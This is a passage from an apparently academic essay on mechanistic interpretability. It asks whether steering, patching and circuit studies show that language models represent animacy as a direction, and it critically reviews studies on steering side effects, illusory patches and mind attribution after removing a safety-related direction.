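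Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that some of the overlap is part of how language works rather than a defect of the model. When they removed the overlap by whitening the vectors (the rescaling that Park and colleagues use to isolate concepts), the fit with human ratings of individual words fell by about 20 per cent.

This makes it harder to say what counts as a side effect. In the human ratings, one of the three main dimensions runs from words like "chair" and "box" to words like "child", "puppies" and "tornado". An animacy direction would probably overlap with it, so steering "rock" towards animacy might make the model describe the rock as active. That could be an error in the direction or a consequence of the concept, since people expect animate things to move. A researcher who counts every such change as a failure would reject a direction for having effects that a conceptual role theory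 requires. Cases with only one of the two properties are more informative, such as coral, which is alive but stays put, or a tornado, which moves but isn't alive. If steering "coral" towards animacy makes both "can die" and "moves quickly" more likely, the direction includes activity as well as life.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity by choosing concepts with no such connection. They generated sentences from a grammar that set voice, tense, sentiment and subject area independently. They then looked for the concepts in the features of sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionaries of directions. By the usual correlational measures, the concepts were well separated. Most features responded to one concept, although each concept was spread over many features.

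Steering gave a different result. For each concept value $i$, such as past tense, they found the feature with the greatest estimated influence on it and calculated

$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_i|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_j|}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the log probability of the intended value, and the sum covers the changes in values of the other concepts. A score of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. The average was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of twelve combinations of model, autoencoder and training data. The best single features did much better, with scores from 0.61 to 2.74. Probes on the last layer supplied the probabilities, so these are changes in the model's internal state and may not all have reached its text. The features were also set to five times their highest normal value, which could have caused some of the interference.

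Mueller and colleagues also steered pairs of features at once. The joint effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with $R^2$ values between 0.93 and 1.00. They infer that the features act on subspaces that don't overlap, but additive effects are poor evidence for this, because two overlapping directions would also have additive effects in a roughly linear system. They also conclude that separate subspaces are not enough for independent control, which is right. If the model computes tense as $f_1 + 0.5 f_2$, the two features can have perpendicular directions and additive effects, and steering $f_2$ will still change the tense.

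### Steering the answer instead of the concept

Experimenters often measure steering with multiple-choice questions, where a direction may favour an answer letter rather than the concept. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this with questions about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They fitted directions on prompts where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the directions. A direction towards "expected" should then favour whichever letter now means "expected". If it still favours C when C means something else, it is steering towards the letter.

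The table gives the average change in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each figure is the gain in log probability for the target over the starting point, after subtracting the effect of random directions of the same length.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Gain for the original letter | Gain for the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
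| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the two explanations predict the same result, so an ordinary steering experiment could not have distinguished them. Gao and colleagues also identified the part of each direction that most affects the model's preference between letters. This part made up 15.4 per cent of the direction's squared length and accounted for 96.3 per cent of the letter effect, while the rest of the direction accounted for 1 per cent. When they fitted the directions at the end of the scenario, before the model had processed the question and the options, the letter effect almost disappeared.

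This pattern did not hold in every test. Qwen2.5-7B favoured the meaning over the letter in a fuller version of the test that also varied the order of the options and replaced A, B and C with other symbols. The four models together also favoured the meaning on a different set of moral judgements. The directions used for that set came from middle layers, and in the main experiment the letter effect dominated only in later layers, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference.

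For animacy, the lesson is to avoid fitting the direction just before a model answers "A" for animate. Swapping the letters is an easy check, and measuring what the model writes freely is also useful. Gao and colleagues tested published directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in two Llama-2 models. The refusal direction strongly changed multiple-choice scores but not free answers, while the sycophancy direction increased sycophancy only in free answers.

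### A direction that works by accident

Makelov and colleagues showed how patching can create an effect that the model does not normally produce, even though it uses scores from real inputs and so seems safer than steering. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that turns an input $x$ into $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

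Next, we patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, a direction that leaves out the third unit. If the network is processing 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The output changes because the patch transfers the difference in the first unit to the second, which is normally inactive, but the result makes it look as if the direction carried the value of $x$.

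The same thing can happen in a language model. Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "Mary and John were in the shop, and John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". One of the facts the model uses is the order of the two names. Earlier work had found that this information reaches the later layers mainly through a few attention heads, which move information between words, and had found no significant contribution from a nearby block of 3,072 hidden units. The model compresses those 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the block can't affect the rest of the model.

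Makelov and colleagues used alignment search to find one direction in this block and another in the output of the whole layer. They measured how far patching each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. At a 100 per cent reduction, the two names are equally likely, and above that the model prefers the wrong one.

| What they patched | In the block of hidden units | In the layer's activation |
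|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the hidden units, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part of the direction, which can't influence the output by itself. Patching the entire block had a small effect opposite to that of patching the direction. In the layer's activation, where "disconnected" means having no direct effect on the three attention heads that mainly choose the name, all three patches had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction in the layer's activation is faithful to the model's computation and the one in the hidden units is an illusion.

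They found illusory directions for factual recall too. A patch could make GPT-2 XL place a landmark in the wrong city, but the effect vanished without the disconnected part. They also showed that such patches are nearly equivalent to a common method of editing facts that makes a small change to one layer's weights. This would explain the earlier finding that these edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a model stores a fact or a concept.

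Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that everyone would accept. They attributed the cases in GPT-2 to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The three-unit network supports their first point. The direction (1, −1, 2) varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and (−1, 1, 1) affects the output but is constant. Their sum, (0, 0, 3), points along the third unit. In these coordinates, the third unit, which supposedly carries the whole signal, is a mixture of those two directions, and $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ carries the whole signal instead.

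Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the small network depend on the choice of coordinates, but they answer that a similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would have to mix separate components of the model. This is a good answer because the hidden units affect the rest of the model only through one known matrix, which gives us reason to treat the components as units. But a direction with a disconnected part isn't necessarily illusory. That depends on how much of the effect remains when the disconnected part is removed.

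An optimised search tends to select such mixtures. In the four-noun model, patching from "teacher" into "hammer" along (0, 1), the only coordinate that affects the output, raises the hammer's output from −1 to 1. Patching along about (0.38, 0.92) raises it the most, to 1.41. A search that rewards the largest change would therefore include some animacy, even though animacy has no effect of its own, because it increases the difference between the two nouns' scores and so moves the hammer further along the direction.

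### When any model matches any hypothesis

Alignment search is based on causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements a sequence of steps if interventions on the network match interventions on the steps. This definition doesn't require the match to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without some such restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly with any algorithm for it. If the researcher lets alignment search use more than rotations, a perfect match may therefore not show which algorithm the network uses.

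The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the exact input from the activation, compute the algorithm's output for that input, and produce a new activation that makes the remaining layers give that output. The researcher then attributes to the model a computation that the map performed.

This also happened in practice, with maps learned from data. Sutter and colleagues used the same kind of sentence about two names and hypothesized that the model first determines the order of the names. With a flexible map, they reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

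These results are a reason to distrust flexible maps, but they don't justify linear ones. Restricting an animacy experiment to one direction assumes that the model encodes animacy linearly, which may be what the experiment is meant to test. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. In the meantime, testing on new examples helps, since the flexible map's accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training. An animacy study should therefore test the direction on nouns that the search never used and run the same search on a model with random weights.

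### Claims that go beyond the intervention

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* sorts such problems using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions. The lowest level covers whether two things are associated, the middle level covers whether changing one changes the other, and the highest covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Probing provides evidence at the lowest level, while steering, ablation and patching provide evidence at the middle level. Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one.

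On this view, successful patching shows that a component is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that it is necessary or the only component that could do so. Successful steering gives a way to control an output, but claiming that the direction is a variable in the model's own computation requires more evidence. The direction should work on different kinds of text, leave unrelated properties unchanged, and combine predictably with other interventions.

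The paper seems too pessimistic about language models when it treats necessity in a particular case as a question for the highest level, where evidence is scarce. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same model with and without the animacy direction, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. The difficulty is deciding what else to hold fixed. If other components respond to the ablation and restore the right answer, the direction was necessary only when those components were frozen. Researchers should therefore report whether they froze the other components.

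The same paper examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of them to assert more than the method had shown. That estimate depended on how the annotators interpreted words such as "encodes", so it measures possible misunderstanding, not false results. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, found that none of ten interpretability papers had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. They chose the ten deliberately, but a second audit of 30 also found no such sections. Instead, papers often presented a good score on some test, such as the effect of an ablation, as if it settled the causal question.

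### Parts of a mechanism

Philosophers of science have similarly asked what makes something in the brain part of the mechanism for an activity, rather than just a cause or effect of it. Carl Craver gave the best-known answer in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A component belongs to the mechanism if it is physically part of the system, if changing the component changes the activity, and if changing the activity changes the component. He called this relation mutual manipulability.

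For example, neuroscientists test whether a brain region is part of the mechanism for remembering a route by damaging or stimulating it and observing the effect on navigation. They also record the region's activity while an animal navigates. This second test helps exclude mere preconditions. A person needs a beating heart to solve a crossword, for instance, but the heart's activity hardly changes when they start one.

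Interpretability has equivalents of both tests. Steering and ablation change the component and measure the effect on the activity. Probing changes the input, which changes the activity, and then measures the component. In the four-noun model, the direction (1, 0) is not part of the mechanism, because changing its score doesn't affect the output, even though the score changes with the noun.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter criticized mutual manipulability in 2016. They argued that an activity consists of what its parts do, so any intervention that changes the activity must change some of the parts directly. They called such interventions fat-handed. Bert Leuridan had objected in 2012 that two things could affect each other without one being part of the other.

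Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich accepted in 2021 that the supposed interventions on an activity are really interventions on its inputs. In their revised account, a component belongs to the mechanism if it lies on a causal path between the input that starts the activity and the output that completes it. This account suits neural networks, where researchers know every connection. It also gives a reason to reject the illusory direction in GPT-2. That direction passes the original test, because its score changes with the order of the names and patching it changes the prediction. But most of the variation in its score comes from a part that doesn't affect the output, and the part that does affect the output hardly varies with the input.

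Neither version excludes preconditions in a language model. Every word passes through the first layer on its way to the output, and different words produce different activations there. The first layer is therefore part of the mechanism for everything the model does, whereas the heart is not part of the mechanism for solving crosswords.

A component can also be part of a mechanism without being part of a concept, because a mechanism is always for some activity. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the component that favours the letter C appears to be a real part of how the models answer multiple-choice questions, but nobody would say that a preference for C is part of the concept EXPECTED. The same goes for an animacy direction that only helps a model choose "who".

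Testing a more relevant activity still doesn't fully separate a concept's meaning from well-known facts about the thing. A model uses some component to recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but being in Paris is not part of the concept of the Eiffel Tower, since people could go on thinking about the same tower if someone moved it to Rome. For the same reason, ablating a direction that the model needs for "cats are animals" can't settle the dispute between Katz and Putnam over whether being an animal is part of the meaning of "cat". The result would be the same whether the direction carried meaning or a well-known fact.

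Ablation can also fail to reveal a direction's role in a concept. If a model has two copies of its animacy information and either is enough, ablating one changes nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the direction has no part in the concept. Ablating both could remove the concept. In that case, the concept depends on at least one state carrying the animacy information, and the experiment has to remove every state that does.

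## What interventions have shown about animacy

A researcher has to find every state that carries animacy information before removing them all. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Samuele Punzo, Giovanni Cinà and Sandro Pezzelle, July 2026) looks for the components that make a model predict a person in one sentence and an inanimate cause in another. Other researchers have changed a direction unrelated to animacy and found that models then attribute more of a mind to animals, oceans and robots.

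### Sentences that call for a person or a cause

"The victim was examined by the" probably continues with a person, such as "doctor", while "The victim was blinded by the" could easily continue with "light". Only the verb differs, so swapping activations between the two sentences isolates the verb's effect. The pairs in the BLiMP benchmark can't be used this way because they differ only in the final noun. The model has processed the same words in both sentences when it predicts that noun, so swapping activations would change nothing.

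Punzo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 propose nouns and verbs in ten subject areas, including buildings, cooking and clothing. Each area had 20 nouns, 10 verbs that suggest a person and 10 verbs that suggest a cause, which gave 20,000 pairs of sentences. They had 9,532 pairs left after discarding implausible pairs and words that any tested model splits into several tokens. They tested GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B.

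Since no single next word is correct, they compared a list $A$ of 401 to 450 animate nouns, depending on the model, with a similarly long list $I$ of inanimate ones. A logit is the number a model gives a possible next word before it converts these numbers to probabilities. The score for an unfinished sentence $x$ is

$$m(x) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \text{logit}(a \mid x) - \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \text{logit}(i \mid x)$$

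The difference between two words' logits is the log odds of one against the other, so $m$ is the average log odds of an animate noun against an inanimate one. A score of 1 means the animate nouns are typically about 2.7 times as probable. Because the lists are long, "captain" alone can't determine the score in a sentence about a ship. But "captain" is only one of more than 400 nouns, so the score is a poor guide to the words the model is most likely to produce.

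A model succeeded on a pair if its score was positive for the person sentence and negative for the cause sentence. Guessing would succeed on 25 per cent of pairs, and the models succeeded on 45 to 50 per cent. GPT-2 Small, by far the smallest and oldest, did as well as the best of the others. A model could fail even though the verb moved its preference the right way, for example with scores of 1.2 after "examined" and 0.3 after "blinded". The search for components used only pairs on which the model succeeded, so the results describe about half of the pairs.

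Some of the labels are also doubtful. All four models distinguished "The robe was tailored by the" from "The robe was faded by the" by at least 3.4 points. They barely distinguished "The program was reviewed by the" from "The program was encrypted by the", as would be expected, since people both review and encrypt programs.

Harm is a more serious confound. The sample verbs in the instructions to GPT-5.4 include "crushed", "destroyed", "flooded" and "deleted" for causes, and "rescued", "inspected", "designed" and "published" for persons. Nearly all the sample verbs for causes describe damage, while few of those for persons do. A model could succeed partly by predicting a thing after a harmful verb. Verbs such as "murdered", which is harmful but requires a person, and "warmed", which is harmless but suits the sun, would separate the effect of harm from that of animacy.

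### Finding the connections that matter

Punzo and colleagues treated each model as a network of components. These are the attention heads and the MLPs, which are blocks of hidden units that process one word at a time. Each component reads the sum of the outputs of earlier ones. Patching every connection separately would take far too long, since their figures imply that Qwen 3 has about 690,000. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects from slopes instead. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$,

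$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_{x_v} L, \qquad L = -m$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the person sentence, $z'_u$ is its output in the cause sentence and $x_v$ is the input to $v$. The first factor is the change that a swap would make, and the second is how quickly the loss $L$ responds to changes in the input of $v$.

A slope at one point can be misleading. Suppose $m$ equals the value on a connection up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger values, and the connection carries 3 in the person sentence and 0 in the cause sentence. The slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero, although swapping the values would lower $m$ from 1 to 0. The version that Punzo and colleagues used averages the slope at $n$ points between the two values:

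$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_{x_v} L\!\left(z'_u + \tfrac{k}{n}(z_u - z'_u)\right)$$

In the example, the slope of the loss is −1 for a third of the way and zero for the rest, so with many points the average is −1/3. The estimate is then $(0 - 3) \times (-1/3) = 1$, which is the true increase in the loss.

These estimates only rank the connections. To test the top-ranked ones, Punzo and colleagues ran the cause sentence, gave the chosen connections their values from the person sentence, and calculated

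$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{cause}}}{m_{\text{person}} - m_{\text{cause}}}$$

If the person sentence scores 1.5, the cause sentence −0.5 and the patched run 1.2, the patch recovers 1.7 of the 2-point difference, so faithfulness is 85 per cent. Accuracy is a separate measure, because a faithful set of connections can still give the wrong answer. If the scores are 0.1 and −1.9, recovering 85 per cent of the difference gives only −0.2, which still favours inanimate nouns.

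### A large circuit with a small core

A circuit is a set of connections that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. For each model, Punzo and colleagues chose the smallest set they tested that reached 85 per cent faithfulness. This set contained 1.74 per cent of the connections in Qwen 3 and between 7 and 13 per cent in the other models. Accuracy was between 94 and 98 per cent on pairs that they hadn't used to find the circuits. Random sets of the same size had almost no effect, and repeating the search on different samples of 500 pairs found mostly the same connections.

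They also tested the 20 highest-ranked connections by setting them to their values from the cause sentence while the model processed the person sentence. The last column of the table shows the most damaging of the other sets of 20 they tried.

| Model | Connections in the circuit | Faithfulness of the circuit | Faithfulness of the model without the top 20 | Faithfulness without another 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
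| GPT-2 Small | 1,342 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

The circuits are large. The animacy circuit in GPT-2 Small involves 109 of the model's 158 components, counting the input and output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used 26 attention heads to explain how the same model chooses between Mary and John in the sentences that Makelov and colleagues later studied. The two teams used different methods, so the counts aren't strictly comparable, but Punzo and colleagues are probably right that the animacy circuit is less localised. Its MLPs also matter much more than its attention heads.

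Without the top 20 connections, accuracy fell to between 2 and 11 per cent, but it's less clear what those connections do. One of the highest-ranked runs from the input to the first MLP, so it carries the words themselves. Giving it the value from the cause sentence is nearly the same as replacing "examined" with "blinded" in everything the first MLP computes. The model then processes the person sentence as if it were the cause sentence, which explains why accuracy fell well below guessing.

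Any task that depends on the verb might fail in the same way. If the model also no longer ranked "surgeon" above "plumber" after "The patient was anaesthetised by the", the top connections would be needed for processing verbs in general. The study doesn't test this, because its controls compare different connections on the same task.

Punzo and colleagues also removed the top 20 connections and searched again for a circuit among the rest, but found none with a faithfulness above 0.06. This adds little to the first test, because using all the remaining connections is the same intervention as removing the top 20. Still, the two results make it unlikely that these models have a second copy of the information that reaches the output by another route and is enough for this task.

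### A probe at the first layer

The two kinds of verb already separate in the vectors that enter the first layer. Punzo and colleagues reduced these vectors to the two directions along which they vary most, and the verbs for persons and for causes formed clearly different groups in every model. The reduction didn't use the labels, so this is better evidence than a probe's training accuracy, since a probe could memorise the 200 or fewer verbs.

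A probe fitted to these vectors would probably work well on new verbs too, and the model does use the information. But the probe would detect what kind of agent a verb suggests, whereas an animacy direction is supposed to detect whether a thing is animate. Being blinded, for example, is not an inanimate thing, even if the verb suggests an inanimate agent. The vectors also depend only on the word and not on the text before it, so "struck" would have the same score after a paragraph about a robbery as after one about a storm. That score alone can't be what ANIMATE is in a model that can accept a talking oar as a character.

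The first MLP reads this information but contributes little directly to the preference for animate nouns. Most direct contributions come from later MLPs. The model therefore transforms the difference between the verbs several times before it becomes a difference between "doctor" and "light", and a direction fitted at the start may have no counterpart in later layers. Steering along that direction would also be hard to interpret. If pushing "blinded" towards "examined" makes "doctor" more likely, this only confirms that the verb matters, which was already clear.

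Fitting the probe at the last word in a late layer has the opposite problem: it might detect only that the model is about to produce a word for a person. The layers in between are more promising. In Llama 3.2, an attention head at "by" attends mainly to the verb, and a later head at "the" attends mainly to "by". This is consistent with the information moving along the sentence in two steps, though the pattern is less clear in the other models. The heads attend to nearly the same positions in both sentences of a pair, so the difference seems to lie in the information they pass on.

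### New sentences and new nouns

If the circuits handle animacy in general, they should also work on other material. Punzo and colleagues first used 1,000 sentence openings from BLiMP, such as "Amanda was respected by some", with the original lists of nouns. Then they kept their own sentences but replaced the nouns with about 100 names of people and 100 names of places, organisations, products and works. Finally, they combined the BLiMP openings with the names.

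The table gives accuracy in per cent, with faithfulness in brackets where the test had matched pairs. The published faithfulness figures for the two BLiMP tests only repeat the circuits' scores on the original sentences. The whole models score 100 per cent on the original sentences with names because Punzo and colleagues kept only the pairs the models got right.

| Model | BLiMP openings, original nouns: whole model | Same test: original circuit | Original sentences, names: original circuit | Same test: newly fitted circuit | BLiMP openings, names: whole model | Same test: original circuit |
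|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 85 | 95 | 69 (0.53) | 93 (1.03) | 86 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92 | 70 | 83 (0.79) | 92 (1.02) | 84 | 47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89 | 91 | 89 (0.91) | 95 (1.54) | 94 | 17 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 84 | 33 | 79 (0.60) | 96 (1.02) | 94 | 52 |

Punzo and colleagues conclude that the circuits usually transfer when either the sentences or the nouns change but fail when both change. They suggest that Qwen's circuit did badly on the BLiMP openings because it is small, but it is small only as a share of the model. It has 12,017 connections, more than the GPT-2 and Gemma circuits combined.

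High and low BLiMP scores are both hard to interpret because every opening requires an animate noun. A circuit with a fixed bias towards persons would score 100 per cent, and one with the opposite bias would score zero. GPT-2's circuit scores 95 per cent with ordinary nouns, better than the whole model, and 5 per cent with names, far worse than guessing. Both scores could come from a bias that depends on the word list and not on the sentence. The tests would be much more informative if they included an equal number of openings that require an inanimate noun.

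The original sentences with names are a fairer test because they include both kinds of verb. On these sentences, the circuits recovered 53 to 91 per cent of the difference. But the test counts only the first token of each name, which is a weakness because a token like "Victoria" can begin the name of a queen or a lake.

A new search on the sentences with names found better circuits, which overlapped with the originals. In GPT-2, the smallest new circuit to reach 85 per cent faithfulness had 995 connections, of which 687 were also in the original. A random set of that size would have shared about a tenth. In Llama, 1,272 of the new circuit's 1,358 connections were also in the original. The models reuse some connections for both lists of targets, although part of the overlap may again come from processing the verb.

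Transfer has also been partial in another task. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure* (2025) intervened on sentences in which a word such as "who" is separated from the verb it belongs to. The effects generalised across many types of construction, but they were stronger when the words matched in properties such as animacy. So even a grammatical mechanism may work slightly differently for animate and inanimate nouns, which makes a single compact mechanism for animacy itself seem less likely.

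### From a circuit to a direction

Even complete transfer would not have shown that ANIMATE is a direction. Each connection in the circuit carries a whole vector, so patching one in GPT-2 replaces 768 numbers. Punzo and colleagues say they haven't identified the features involved. To test a direction $w$, one could patch only the part of each vector that lies along $w$, for example by replacing that part of the vector for "hammer" with the corresponding part for "dog".

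If faithfulness stayed near 85 per cent, the direction would carry most of the information the circuit uses, whereas a fall to 10 per cent would mean the circuit depends mainly on something else. Each MLP transforms its input, so a single $w$ may not suit the whole circuit, and a fair test would probably fit a separate direction at each important component.

The choice of nouns also limits the conclusion. The animate nouns all name people and neither list contains animals, so "wolf" would not count toward either list after "The sheep was eaten by the". The study provides no evidence about ghosts or the objects that come alive in Hanna and colleagues' stories.

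### Animacy and the choice of the passive

Animacy can influence the form of a sentence as well as the kind of noun a model expects after a verb. Li, Cong and Francis (2026) studied how it affects GPT-2 Small's choice between active and passive structures and, according to Punzo and colleagues, identified attention heads that mediate the effect. A head mediates an effect if some of the effect passes through it. For example, replacing "sandbag" with "man" might make "who's being punched by the woman" more likely than "that the woman is punching", and this change might be smaller if the head kept the output it had for "sandbag".

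This result would not yet show that the heads carry animacy. *Mapping Concepts Onto Linguistic Structure* (Fukumura, 2026) describes recent research on people which suggests that animacy affects their choice of sentence structure indirectly, by influencing how they assign thematic roles, such as who acts and who is acted upon, to positions in the sentence. If GPT-2 works in a similar way, the heads could carry information about who is likely to act, and animacy would matter only because animate things usually do the acting. Comparing a sleeping guard with an alert one would be a useful check, because both are animate but only the alert one is likely to act.

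Both studies used GPT-2 Small, so researchers could test whether the same direction contributes to both behaviours. A direction that made "doctor" more likely after "examined by the" and also influenced the choice of the passive would be a better candidate for part of ANIMATE than one that did only one or the other. If the two circuits shared no relevant direction, the concept might still depend on both, but would be harder to describe as a single direction.

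### The minds of animals and oceans

Punzo and colleagues looked for components that the model uses for animacy. Other evidence comes from changing something else and finding that answers about animals change. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) studied how safety training affects the way models describe minds. They compared three chat models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B) before and after removing a direction related to that training.

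The main measure was a modified version of a questionnaire that psychologists use to study anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to other things. It had five questions about animals, such as cheetahs, five about other natural things, such as the ocean, five about technology and three about chatbots. Models answered each question 100 times on a scale from 0 to 10. Five hundred people in the United States answered similar questions.

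In the first paper, from March 2026, removing the direction raised ratings by an estimated 1.62 points for animals, 2.32 for other natural things and 0.74 for humans. The increase for humans was at the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.050$). *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in July, used the same three models, so it isn't an independent replication. It added another intervention, steering along a direction associated with a model's agreement that it is conscious.

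| What the questions were about | Original models | Safety-related direction removed | Consciousness direction added | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Other natural things | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

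Every increase was statistically significant except those for humans. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training suppresses the attribution of minds to non-human things in general, including harmless attributions to animals. They also report that the altered models expressed more belief in God and the supernatural, and answered 95 survey questions about values, religion and feelings more like people do.

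On the questions about minds, though, the altered models' answers were less like people's overall. The original models' scores were within 0.2 points of the human average for every category except animals. Removing the direction brought the score for animals closer to the human average but moved the other three categories almost two points away from it. Adding the consciousness direction moved those three more than four points away and pushed animals above the human average.

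For animacy, the gap between animals and other natural things matters more than how high the ratings are. People rated animals 3.89 points higher than things like the ocean. The original models rated them 1.78 points higher, and the gap shrank to 1.26 when the safety-related direction was removed and to 0.55 when the consciousness direction was added. Both interventions made the models attribute minds to animals more readily but distinguish animals less from things like the ocean. With the consciousness direction added, every category scored about 7, which suggests that the direction pushed the models towards a particular answer.

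The interventions had little measurable effect on Theory of Mind, the ability to work out what someone believes or wants. In the July paper, the removal changed accuracy on two Theory of Mind tests by −1.4 and +0.2 percentage points. In the March paper, the estimated changes on the same tests were +2.4 and −4.2 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the estimates differ by about four points between papers, so a modest effect is still possible.

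Kim and colleagues also compared directions in Llama-3-8B before and after its training as a chat model. Averaged over layers, the angle between the safety direction and a direction for mind attribution widened from 100° to 110°, while the angle between the safety and Theory of Mind directions stayed at 86°. As a control, they replaced mental qualities in the questions with physical or functional ones, such as durability. The angle for this control didn't change significantly, so the widening seems specific to minds. Asking the altered models the control questions would also help, because if their ratings of the ocean's durability rose as well, the higher ratings for minds would partly reflect a general tendency to give higher numbers.

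### Changing how a concept is applied

A direction can change how a concept is applied without being part of it. Consider a bartender whose employer tells her to refuse anyone who looks under 25. She will now treat fewer customers as adults, but her concept of an adult hasn't changed, and the instruction is not part of it. A safety-related direction could affect a model's ratings in the same way. In a simple model,

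$$r(x) = a\,s(x) + b$$

where $s(x)$ is how strongly the model represents $x$ as having a mind, $r(x)$ is the rating it gives, $a$ is how much the rating depends on that representation, and $b$ is its general willingness to give high ratings. An intervention that changes only $b$ alters every answer and leaves the concept alone.

The results after removing the safety-related direction fit this account fairly well. Ratings for all non-human things rose together, by between 1.6 and 2.1 points for the four categories that people also rated. Belief in God rose too, which would be a strange effect of damaging or repairing a concept of animals. Theory of Mind also barely changed, as one would expect if the model still had the concept of a mind. (That last point is weaker than it looks, since these tests are mostly about people, whose ratings hardly changed either.)

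On the opposing reading, the interventions do alter the concept. If only $b$ had changed, the gap between animals and oceans would have stayed the same, but it shrank. The limits of the scale don't explain this, because the gap also shrinks if one treats each rating as a share of 10 and converts it to log odds, from 0.84 for the original models to 0.51 after the removal and 0.28 with the consciousness direction added. A conceptual role theorist could argue that a model which rates the ocean almost as highly as a cheetah no longer has our concept of a minded thing, since part of having that concept is applying it to the right things. On that view, whatever maintains the difference is part of the concept, even if researchers first found it while studying safety.

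This argument is stronger for the consciousness direction than for the safety-related one. Before chat training, the consciousness direction had a cosine of about 0.26 with the direction for mind attribution, and adding it removed more than two thirds of the gap between animals and oceans. But the gap could have shrunk because $a$ fell while $s$ stayed the same. The model would then still represent the difference, but its ratings would no longer reflect it. A probe for $s$ in the altered models could test this. If the probe separated cheetahs from oceans as well as before, the change would be in how the model answers. If it didn't, the problem Fodor and Lepore raised would remain, because the model might have kept the concept and acquired a new belief about oceans.

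## Testing whether the direction supports the concept's inferences

Ratings of cheetahs and oceans show how a model applies a concept. On most theories that allow concepts to have parts, a concept must also support the right conclusions. If an animacy direction is part of a model's concept, altering that direction should change whether the model concludes that a thing breathes, can die and can have offspring.

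### Consequences and unrelated facts

A researcher can ask a model yes-or-no questions about a noun such as "dog", remove the animacy direction from the activations at that noun, and ask again. Some questions should concern consequences of animacy, and others should concern facts that have nothing to do with it. If $\Delta_q$ is the fall in the log odds of the correct answer to question $q$, the effect on the consequences $C$, over and above the effect on the unrelated facts $U$, is

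$$E = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{q \in C} \Delta_q - \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{q \in U} \Delta_q$$

Suppose the log odds fall by 2.1 for "breathes", 1.8 for "can die" and 1.5 for "has offspring", but only by 0.3 for "is smaller than a horse", 0.2 for "has four legs" and 0.1 for "is often brown". Then $E$ is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. If all six fell by 1.8, $E$ would be 0, and the intervention would have damaged the model's predictions about dogs in general.

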